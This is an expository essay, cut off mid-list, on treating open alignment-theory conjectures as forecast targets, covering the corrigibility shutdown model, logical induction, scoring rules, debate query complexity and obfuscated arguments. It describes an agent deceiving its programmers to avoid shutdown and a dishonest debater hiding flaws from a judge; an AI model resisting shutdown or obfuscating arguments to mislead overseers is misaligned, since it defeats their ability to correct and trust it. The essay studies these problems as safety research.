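# Open formal conjectures in alignment theory as prediction targets

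## What an open formal conjecture is and how a forecast of one is scored

Alignment theory uses mathematical arguments to study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers work with simplified models of agents and the people who oversee them, and try to prove which safety guarantees hold in those models and which are impossible.

Some open questions in alignment theory are formal conjectures, claims in defined mathematical terms that nobody has yet proved or disproved. People who know the field often have an opinion about such a claim long before a proof exists, and they can state that opinion as a credence, the probability they give to the claim being true. One can test those credences only if everyone agrees beforehand on the claim and on which event will settle it.

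### From a worry to a statement

Many researchers worry that a capable AI agent will resist shutdown, since a switched-off agent can no longer pursue its goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, cites theoretical work that describes self-preservation as a near-universal by-product of pursuing goals. Worded this way, the worry cannot be proved or refuted, because "capable", "resist" and "will" could each mean several things, and a critic and a defender may well have different meanings in mind.

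*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalises a small part of the worry. In its model, an agent first takes one action from a finite list. It then observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and the probability of a press depends on that first action. Finally, it takes a second action, and some of the available second actions count as shutting down. The agent maximises expected utility, which means that a utility function gives every outcome a number and the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. If nobody presses the button, the numbers come from the programmers' (possibly mistaken) description of the agent's task. If somebody does, shutting down has a fixed utility c and anything else has a lower one.

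Now let the agent choose between an ordinary first action and a manipulative one, which does slightly worse at the task but makes a press less likely, say by deceiving the programmers. Write v(a) for the task value of action a when the button stays unpressed. The expected utility of a is then

E[U; a] = P(no press; a) · v(a) + P(press; a) · c

and Soares and colleagues prove that for every such pair of actions there is a threshold ζ with the following property: whenever c is below ζ, the agent prefers the manipulative action. Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Let the ordinary action be worth 10 with a 50 per cent chance of a press, and the manipulative one 9 with a 10 per cent chance. The first has expected utility 5 + 0.5c, the second 8.1 + 0.1c, and the second is larger exactly when c is below 7.75. An agent that earns less than that for shutting down will pay to keep the button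 unpressed.

The theorem's terms are more precise, but they don't quite match what people worry about. In the theorem, "resisting shutdown" means accepting a loss on the task to make a press of the shutdown button less likely. As Soares and colleagues admit, this definition leaves out some manipulation and includes some innocent behaviour. For example, nobody would call it manipulation if an agent took extra trouble to make its subsystems obey shutdown commands, yet this may reassure the programmers and so lower the chance of a press.

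The quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", and their order matter just as much. It is true that every pair of actions has a threshold, but false that a single threshold works for every agent. If the manipulative action in the example lowers the chance of a press only from 50 to 49 per cent, the threshold drops from 7.75 to −41. The English sentence "an agent that values shutdown too little will resist it" could mean either claim.

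The standard of proof also matters. To most mathematicians, a proof is an argument that experts can check and accept. Under a stricter standard, it is a derivation from a fixed list of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers), in steps so small that a computer can verify them. Sometimes the axioms are part of the claim itself. The first open problem that Levine poses to mathematicians in *Math for AI safety* (2026) concerns Löb's theorem, by which φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic if the sentence "if φ is provable, then φ" has one. Levine asks how long the proof of φ must be, given the length of the proof of that sentence. The question has no answer until somebody specifies the proof system, the scheme for coding formulas as numbers and the formula that expresses provability. Even then, the answer is a function, and a forecaster needs a yes-or-no question.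 A usable target would be the claim that, for one named system and coding, the length of the second proof grows at most polynomially in the length of the first.

### The usual objects

Many of the objects in alignment conjectures come from complexity theory, which measures how much time, memory or help a computation needs. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as a working definition of "efficient" because the alternative is often exponential growth. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, a completed grid certifies that a Sudoku puzzle of any size has a solution, and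 it is easy to check even if it was hard to find.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. Many of the hardest are questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts at most polynomially many moves. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can try all certificates one after another, reusing the same space. Most researchers expect the three classes to differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

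A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits, and its size is the number of gates. An oracle is a black box that answers individual queries, and a computation that uses one is measured by the number of queries it makes. In the theory of AI debate, the oracle represents human judgement.

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, which is expected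 utility maximisation over time.

### How a conjecture can end

The simplest outcomes for a conjecture are proof and disproof. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes open problems for outside researchers. One problem in its *Computational Complexity Theory* concerns a debate protocol in which one AI system, the estimator, assigns probabilities to another's claims. The existing proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI thinks exponential time is probably unavoidable and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample.

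A conjecture may also turn out to be independent of the axioms, meaning that they prove neither it nor its negation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how an unprovable generalisation can arise from an ordinary computer program. Suppose the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. One can prove this for any single input by running the program, but suppose the axioms are too weak to prove it for all inputs. Independence is always relative to the axioms chosen. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (if it is consistent), but set theory can prove it easily.

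Other conjectures are only partly resolved, by a reduction to a famous open problem such as whether P ≠ NP. If someone proves the conjecture assuming P ≠ NP, most specialists will treat it as true. If someone instead proves that the conjecture implies P ≠ NP, it may still be true, but proving it is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, which complexity theorists have failed to do for half a century.

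Finally, researchers may replace the statement with a better one. The AISI item about the estimator also includes the question of whether "stability", the condition under which the current theorems hold, is the right notion. Soares and colleagues list five conditions a solution to the shutdown problem should meet, but they call these conditions intuitive, find two of them in tension, and leave open how to formalise them. They also expect the eventual theory to look nothing like their own framework. A forecast made in 2015 about "the shutdown problem" would therefore have had no fixed formal statement to be scored against.

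A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines which events settle a forecast and how. For proof, disproof and independence, the rule is fairly easy to draft. It specifies the exact text of the statement, the axioms, the deadline and who decides whether a proof is correct. A rule for reductions is harder to draft. For example, someone might prove in 2028 that a conjecture holds if P ≠ NP. Under a strict rule, the question would stay open, perhaps for the rest of the century, and forecasters who predicted the result would get no credit. A lenient rule needs a list of admissible assumptions, which someone has to write before knowing what the proof will assume.

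Replacement is harder to handle, because definitions in a young field often contain slips. A critic might find a degenerate case that violates the statement, and a week later the authors might repair the definition and prove the repaired version. A rule tied to the printed text would score the conjecture as false even though the repaired version has been proved. If the rule is tied to the underlying idea instead, someone has to decide whether the repaired statement is still the same conjecture, and reasonable people will disagree. Computer-checked proofs do not remove this difficulty. Levine gives the hypothetical case of a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker would accept the proof, and only a human comparing the two statements would notice the difference.

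The probability that a claim is true differs from the probability that somebody will publish an accepted proof by a given date. A specialist might put the first at 0.95 and the second at 0.05, and a carelessly worded question will draw forecasts of both kinds. A question about publication could resolve "yes" if, before 1 January 2030, a proof of the statement in a named version of a named paper passes a proof checker or appears in a refereed venue, and "no" otherwise. A proof that assumes P ≠ NP would count, and a published amendment to the statement would void the question. Voiding is fair to the forecasters but loses data, and the claims dropped for broken definitions may be the ones that people misjudged most.

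### What a probability for a mathematical claim can mean

Ordinary probability theory does not allow a credence of 0.7 in an unproved theorem, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit, even without calculating it. By the same reasoning, every theorem gets probability 1 and every refutable claim gets 0.

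Yet people are uncertain about such things. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. Empirical uncertainty comes from not having seen the input, and observation removes it. Logical uncertainty remains when someone knows both the program and the input but hasn't done the computation, and thinking alone can reduce it.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how remote the textbook rules are as an ideal for real reasoners to approximate. Suppose a probability function gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define this function, then "has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. No program can compute the function either, because arithmetic can define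 every function that a program can compute. Mercier and colleagues then try the most natural weaker framework, which uses provability instead of truth. Arithmetic can define probabilities in this framework, but no program can compute them.

A forecast of 0.7 can be interpreted in more than one way. For the digits of π, a probability can be based on frequency. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a reasoner with no quick way to compute a distant digit should assign 10 per cent to the claim that it is a 7. A conjecture about AI debate doesn't belong to an obvious set of similar claims from which to take a frequency. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes a deductive approach, basing an estimate on heuristic arguments about the mathematical quantity in question. The best-developed alternative is inductive and treats a credence as a price.

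### The logical induction criterion

In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n represents the credence in φ on that day. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every sentence with a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters. A trader is a rule that uses the price history to produce buy and sell orders each day. It is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

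Orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, no price would clear the market for a sentence that asserts "my price is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, where it is true, and switch abruptly to selling it at 50 cents or more, where it is false.

A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a few dollars until the proof appears on the list, then gains 50 cents every day. A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable sequence satisfying the criterion exists for every deductive process. Very roughly, their algorithm merges more and more traders into one large trader and each day searches for prices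 at which that trader makes almost nothing.

How to value shares before a proof arrives is also an issue for resolution criteria. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that a market which pays out only on proof would price provability, so an independent sentence and its negation would both be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader that buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5. Once "φ or ψ" is published as a theorem, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment, although neither share will ever pay out on a proof.

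This criterion implies that the price of each sentence converges to $1 if the sentence is a theorem, to $0 if it is refutable, and to a value strictly in between if it is independent. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if the proofs take much longer to find. If the program instead lists decidable sentences, about 80 per cent of those priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that this frequency converges. The criterion also implies a form of self-trust, which relates current prices to later ones and bears on agents that build successors.

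But these are guarantees about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give the day by which the price of a provable sentence will have come within a given distance of $1, because such a function could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market satisfies the criterion, so its prices could be arbitrary for the first million days. The criterion sets a standard for good reasoning but doesn't give the probability that a particular conjecture is true. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

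### Scoring a forecast

Once a claim resolves, a scoring rule computes a penalty from the forecaster's credence and the outcome. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. The log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

| Credence | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Log loss if true | Log loss if false |
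|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting their actual credence. For a forecaster who gives a conjecture a 0.7 probability of being true, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. The absolute difference between the reported credence and the outcome is not a proper rule, because the same forecaster would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

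The choice between the Brier score and log loss matters most for credences near 0 or 1. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, but the log loss for a credence of 1 in a false claim is infinite. That heavy penalty suits mathematics, where it is tempting to be certain even though a published "proof" may contain an error.

Calibration, the match between stated credences and how often the claims come true, is a weaker test than it looks. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can cheat, for instance by giving 80 per cent to some claims that are surely true to make up for failures elsewhere. Calibration is also hard to judge from a few claims. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 0.8 to each of seven unrelated claims will see four or fewer come true about 15 per cent of the time. Claims in one field are also seldom unrelated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine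 a billion sentences whose truth all depends on the parity of one distant digit of π. A reasoner who sensibly gives each of them 50 per cent will look badly calibrated whether the digit is odd or even. Conjectures that all presuppose P ≠ PSPACE would be linked in much the same way.

The same scoring rules apply whether the forecast comes from a specialist, a crowd or a machine predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose one such predictor, Scientist AI, which is meant to output probabilities for statements without pursuing goals of its own.

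### Four questions for any conjecture

Before putting a credence on a particular conjecture, a forecaster needs to know four things about it.

1. What exactly is the claim? The answer includes the objects, the order of the quantifiers and the version of the text.
2. What do the existing proofs cover? A theorem about a special case can be strong evidence for the general claim or none at all, depending on what made the special case easy.
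3. What would settle the rest? This is where the resolution criterion belongs, with its provisions for conditional proofs and amended statements.
4. What would a yes or a no change? A theorem about a three-step model with a button constrains real systems only as far as they resemble the model. Soares and colleagues stress that they do not expect anyone to use their techniques to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents, and a forecaster can be right about such a theorem and still have learned little about the machines.

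## How few queries a judge needs when debaters have unlimited computing power

The most precisely stated of the seven cases comes from AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question, each give an answer, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner. Training rewards the debaters only for winning, in the hope that a liar will lose because the opponent can expose the lie. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

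### What debate can decide

The question becomes mathematical if we replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. The judge can decide the problems in P without help, and the problems in NP if one AI system may offer a certificate. In a debate, Alice makes a statement x in favour of "yes" and Bob replies with a statement y in favour of "no". If both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when some x succeeds against every y. Each further round adds another "for some" or "for every", and a debate with polynomially many rounds can decide every problem in PSPACE.

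Suppose a machine uses p bits of memory. It has at most 2ᵖ different memory states, so if it ever accepts its input, it does so within 2ᵖ steps. Alice claims that it accepts and writes down the memory state halfway through the run. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After at most p rounds, a single step is left, which the judge can check. A run of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and both halves are correct. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob picks that half.

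Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can try all possible debates one after another. However, the honest debater has to know the state of the computation being debated halfway through an exponentially long run. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps.

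### Counting the bits a judge reads

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long transcript, and human reading time is scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the bits the judge reads, not the length of the transcript. Let f be a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every n-bit input x. Two debaters, one arguing for 0 and the other for 1, alternately write bits. The judge follows a fixed rule that picks which bit of the input or the transcript to read next, based on the bits read so far, and finally announces 0 or 1. The debate query complexity of f, DQC(f), is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate with at most ℓ reads lets the honest debater win on every input.

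The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes f. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate, claiming either that its value doesn't follow from its two inputs or that it is the output gate and Alice has written a 1 there. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. Bob wins if the value doesn't follow from the inputs or if the output is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

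For example, the two-gate circuit (x₁ AND x₂) XOR x₃ outputs 1 on the input 1, 1, 0. To claim that it outputs 0, Alice must lie about at least one gate. If she writes 0 for the AND gate, Bob names that gate, and the judge sees that 1 AND 1 is not 0. If she writes 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the output, Bob names the XOR gate. The judge reads one bit to find the gate and three to check it. These four bits are one more than the whole input, so cross-examination saves queries only on larger inputs.

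The protocol shows that DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3, where s is the number of gates in a circuit that computes f. For a circuit with a billion gates, identifying one gate takes 30 bits, so the judge reads 33 bits of the billion that Alice writes. Recomputing the answer would require the judge to evaluate all billion gates.

The number of reads also has a lower bound. A rule that reads at most ℓ bits can read at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions over all possible runs, because each answer at most doubles the number of possible next positions. If f depends on all n input bits, those positions must include all n, so ℓ must exceed log₂ n. Random choices hardly help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who makes them and may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads.

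The two bounds are close for parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. A chain of n − 1 XOR gates computes the parity of n bits, so the DQC of parity on a million bits is between 20 and 23.

### Which problems need only logarithmically many queries

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems with DQC of order log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the machine a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

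One direction of the proof starts from the ordinary debate for a PSPACE problem. Its judge runs in polynomial time, so a circuit with at most nᶜ gates, for some constant c, can do the judging. In the new debate, Alice writes down that circuit's whole computation, Bob names a faulty gate, and the new judge reads about c·log₂ n + 3 bits. The converse starts from a judge who reads at most a·log₂ n bits. There are fewer than nᵃ positions that such a judge could ever look at, and the debaters can skip any round that contains none of them. The resulting debate has polynomial length, and the judge's rule fits into a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint.

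Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". This figure is right for parity but isn't a bound for every problem, because 20 is log₂ of a million and the theorem allows any constant multiple of that. If the smallest known judging circuit has n² gates, where n is the number of input bits, the protocol needs 43 queries, and with n³ gates it needs 63.

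For any fixed a, PSPACE contains problems whose DQC exceeds a·log₂ n, so this weakness does not come only from the protocol. A machine with polynomial memory can check every judge that reads at most a·log₂ n bits and choose a pattern of answers that none of them produces. Outside PSPACE/poly, DQC can be much higher. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits and far fewer judges that read well under n bits, so most functions of a million bits have a DQC of nearly a million.

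### The open question

Nobody has found a function in P or NP whose DQC is provably more than a few bits above log₂ n. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such a proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Suppose someone proved DQC(f) ≥ log₂ n + 6 for a function f in NP. Since DQC(f) is at most log₂ s + 3, log₂ s would be at least log₂ n + 3, so every circuit for f would need at least 8n gates. They give the best known lower bound for an explicit function as roughly 5n.

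Iwama and Morizumi proved the 5n bound in 2002 for circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) explain in *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* why the choice of gates, called the basis, matters. Parity needs 3(n − 1) gates in the AND/OR/NOT basis, but only n − 1 if XOR gates are available. Over the full basis, which allows every two-input gate, the record in February 2026 was 3.1n, by Li and Yang. This is the relevant record for cross-examination, which works over the full basis because the judge only has to compare three bits with the gate's truth table.

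That record has since risen. In October 2026, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cited a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam for a bound of 3.5n. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) reports that, by 3 November, a revised version of the preprint had reached 4n, up to a logarithmic term, for a function in P.

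A much larger claim followed within weeks. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a lower bound of n(log n)ᵃ, for some positive a, in a long OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. The bound is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether a list contains a repeated entry. For large n, it exceeds every constant multiple of n, including 8n. A separate preprint of 4 December states the result on its own, but neither preprint has been peer reviewed.

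| Gates allowed | Lower bound | Where the function lies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 5n − o(n) | P | conference paper, 2002 |
| All two-input gates | 3.1n − o(n) | P | conference paper, 2022 |
| All two-input gates | 4n − O(log n) | P | preprint, November 2026 |
| All two-input gates | n(log n)ᵃ | P | unreviewed claim, November–December 2026 |
| All two-input gates | order of n√(log n), for infinitely many n | Eᴺᴾ | OpenAI result, cited in a November 2026 preprint |

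The last row, from *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026), shows why "explicit" needs a definition. Eᴺᴾ contains the problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle, and finding hard functions is easier in such a large class. The same is true of DQC, where the diagonal argument for PSPACE already beats log₂ n + 6. Brown-Cohen and colleagues refer to P in their abstract but to NP in their formal corollary.

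The corollary also contains a rounding slip. Its figure of 8n holds only if circuit sizes are powers of two, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume. For n = 1,024 and a circuit with 5n = 5,120 gates, Bob needs 13 bits to name a gate, so the judge reads 16 bits, which is exactly log₂ n + 6. A proof that DQC(f) ≥ log₂ n + 6 would thus be compatible with circuits of size 5n. It would guarantee only more than 4n gates, barely above the November record, and guaranteeing 8n would take a bound of log₂ n + 7. A forecast about the circuit lower bound could therefore resolve differently from one about the DQC bound.

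### Two credences

The conjecture is that some function in NP has DQC of at least log₂ n + 6 for infinitely many n. If it is false, then for every problem in P and all large n, there is a judge whose rule fits into a table with fewer than 64n entries, and a debate of at most linear length. Trying out all such debates takes memory of order n log n, including the table. Every polynomial-time computation, even one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, could then be done in barely more memory than it takes to store the input, given a suitable hint for each input length. Nobody has ruled this out, but it would be astonishing, so a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture seems defensible.

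It should perhaps not be much higher, because complexity theorists may recently have been wrong about something similar. Root.cz reports in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* that OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October. The hypothesis, which researchers had long built on, is that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. A proof checker has accepted a slightly weaker version of the result that still refutes the hypothesis, and the two theorists who first formulated the hypothesis are organising a review with Williams.

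The credence that somebody will prove the DQC bound by a given year also depends on how hard it is to prove circuit lower bounds, where progress was extremely slow for decades. Almost all of that progress came from gate elimination, in which one fixes an input bit, shows that at least c gates become redundant, and repeats until about cn gates are gone. Over the full basis, the coefficient rose from 3 in 1984 to 3.1 in 2022. At that rate, it would take almost two thousand years to reach 8. Carmosino and colleagues also point to functions on which a single substitution eliminates only a constant number of gates, so current versions of the method cannot give more than a linear bound for them.

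A forecaster relying on that record in spring 2026 would have been badly surprised by autumn. There were the new bounds for circuits, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes independent proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, open since 1979. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in response that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

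If the bound for element distinctness holds up, an 8n circuit bound will already exist, so the corollary will no longer be a reason to think the DQC conjecture is out of reach. But a DQC bound implies a circuit bound and not the reverse, and element distinctness shows how little we can infer about debate from a circuit bound. One debater names two entries that are supposedly equal, the other names a position where they differ, and the judge compares the two bits there. A circuit for this judge has to select two bits out of n, which takes roughly 6n gates. By cross-examining this circuit, the debaters bring the DQC down to about log₂ n + 6, however large the circuits for element distinctness have to be. A proof of the conjecture has to rule out every clever debate of this kind, as well as every small circuit. A probability of about 0.15 seems reasonable for a proof by the end of 2030, though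 new results could change it within weeks.

For the design of real debates, the answer would change almost nothing, since no judge would notice one bit more or less. The interest of the question lies in what it would reveal about computation, and in the fact that one can state it exactly:

Will someone publish, by 31 December 2030, an unconditional proof that some problem in NP has DQC(fₙ) ≥ log₂ n + 6 for infinitely many n? The function fₙ gives the problem's yes-or-no answer on n-bit inputs, and DQC is defined as in the February 2026 version of *Debate is efficient with your time*, with both debaters seeing the input. The question resolves "yes" if the proof appears in a refereed venue, or if a proof checker accepts it and two complexity theorists who did not work on it confirm that the formal statement matches the one above. A circuit lower bound alone does not count. The question resolves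 "no" as soon as a disproof is accepted, or at the deadline if there is neither a qualifying proof nor an accepted disproof.

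## Debate between debaters with limited computing power

The guarantees for debate described so far depend on debaters who can find every flaw in an opponent's argument. When Bob chooses which half of an exponentially long computation to dispute, he has to know which half is wrong. An AI system with limited computing power often can't determine this, and a dishonest opponent can exploit that.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

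In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can feasibly find the faulty step. Their simplest illustration is a large composite number. Algorithms such as the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is composite without revealing its factors, and nobody has published an efficient way to find those factors on an ordinary computer.

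Suppose N is the product of two large primes and has 617 digits, and Alice claims that it is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false. He can't tell which, so he disputes one at random, and Alice divides that interval into 1,000 smaller ones. After 103 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge can check whether it divides N. It does only if Bob guessed right every time, which has a chance of about one in 10³⁰⁸. If he had an efficient way to pick the right interval each time, he could factor N.

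The judge can't easily tell this argument from an honest one. Bob's argument that N is composite relies on a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can object that some step of that proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which, just as Bob does about her intervals. Any step the judge checks will be correct in Bob's proof and almost always correct in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than following his proof. They worry about arguments that look less peculiar.

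They also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement G about which both debaters are undecided and argues from two subclaims, "G" and "if G, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether G is true. She can defend any later subclaim P similarly, by picking a new undecided statement H and asserting both "if H, then P" and "if that conditional is true, then P". If P is true, both subclaims are true, and if P is false, exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds of splitting every claim, there would be 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of them false, and each would look equally suspect.

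Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem when people debated physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers tightened the rules to stop evasive and ambiguous answers, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument whose flaw was very hard to locate. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

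The honest arguments were not much easier to judge. In two examples from Barnes and Christiano, each argument already contained about 30 claims when less than half of it had been spelled out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a single final claim was over whether it was nearly 100 per cent or 96 per cent likely to be true, so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side. The researchers report only qualitative observations, with no error rates for the judges, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

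Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. These are roughly the problems where a "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check. This is much less than PSPACE, which debate reaches with computationally unlimited debaters. They also suggest that one can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Theorists proved a precise version of this suggestion six years later.

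### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate (2023) to avoid obfuscation by having Alice write down every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains the protocol with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The reviewer follows a plan written in plain language, and some steps require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws. Alice writes out each step of carrying out the plan and predicts what a human expert would say wherever the plan requires it. Bob then picks one step, and the judge decides the debate by checking that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

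If the plan takes a million steps, checking it directly could require a million human judgements, whereas the debate requires one. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the plan itself, even against a liar with far more computing power. Bob can find any flaw because each step is simple enough for him to check and he has enough computing power to check them all. The protocol also works if experts would sometimes disagree. Alice then predicts the probability of each answer, and the judge tests a disputed prediction by sampling human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised one of their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, so a computer has checked its proof.

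The drawback is the length of the argument. An AI system may answer a question in a few steps using heuristics learned from its training data, while a version that people can follow might be as long as the training data. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person, so that writing everything out would take a million steps. In a two-stage debate, Alice would write her 1,000 steps, Bob would dispute one, and she would explain only that one, for 2,000 steps in total. But Bob would again have to know which step to dispute, and Alice could obfuscate.

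*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one idea for rescuing the shorter debate. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If she claims to know that it has none, he can reveal the factor and expose her. This only works if Bob can generate problems that come with solutions and look like those in the debate. The post describes a problem about cryptographic hash functions for which producing even one solved example is hard. Alice could also answer "I don't know" to the test. According to a reply below the post, its authors didn't know how to formalise the assumption that the two problems are similarly difficult.

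### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the correct answer is yes, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
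2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule agreed beforehand computes a verdict on the claim from the truth values of the subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how their truth values hang together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives every subclaim a provisional truth value, and the rule turns these into a provisional verdict.
5. Alice receives a payment from Bob if his earlier probability differs from the verdict in the direction she predicted, and pays him if it differs in the other direction.
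6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement supplies the verdict.

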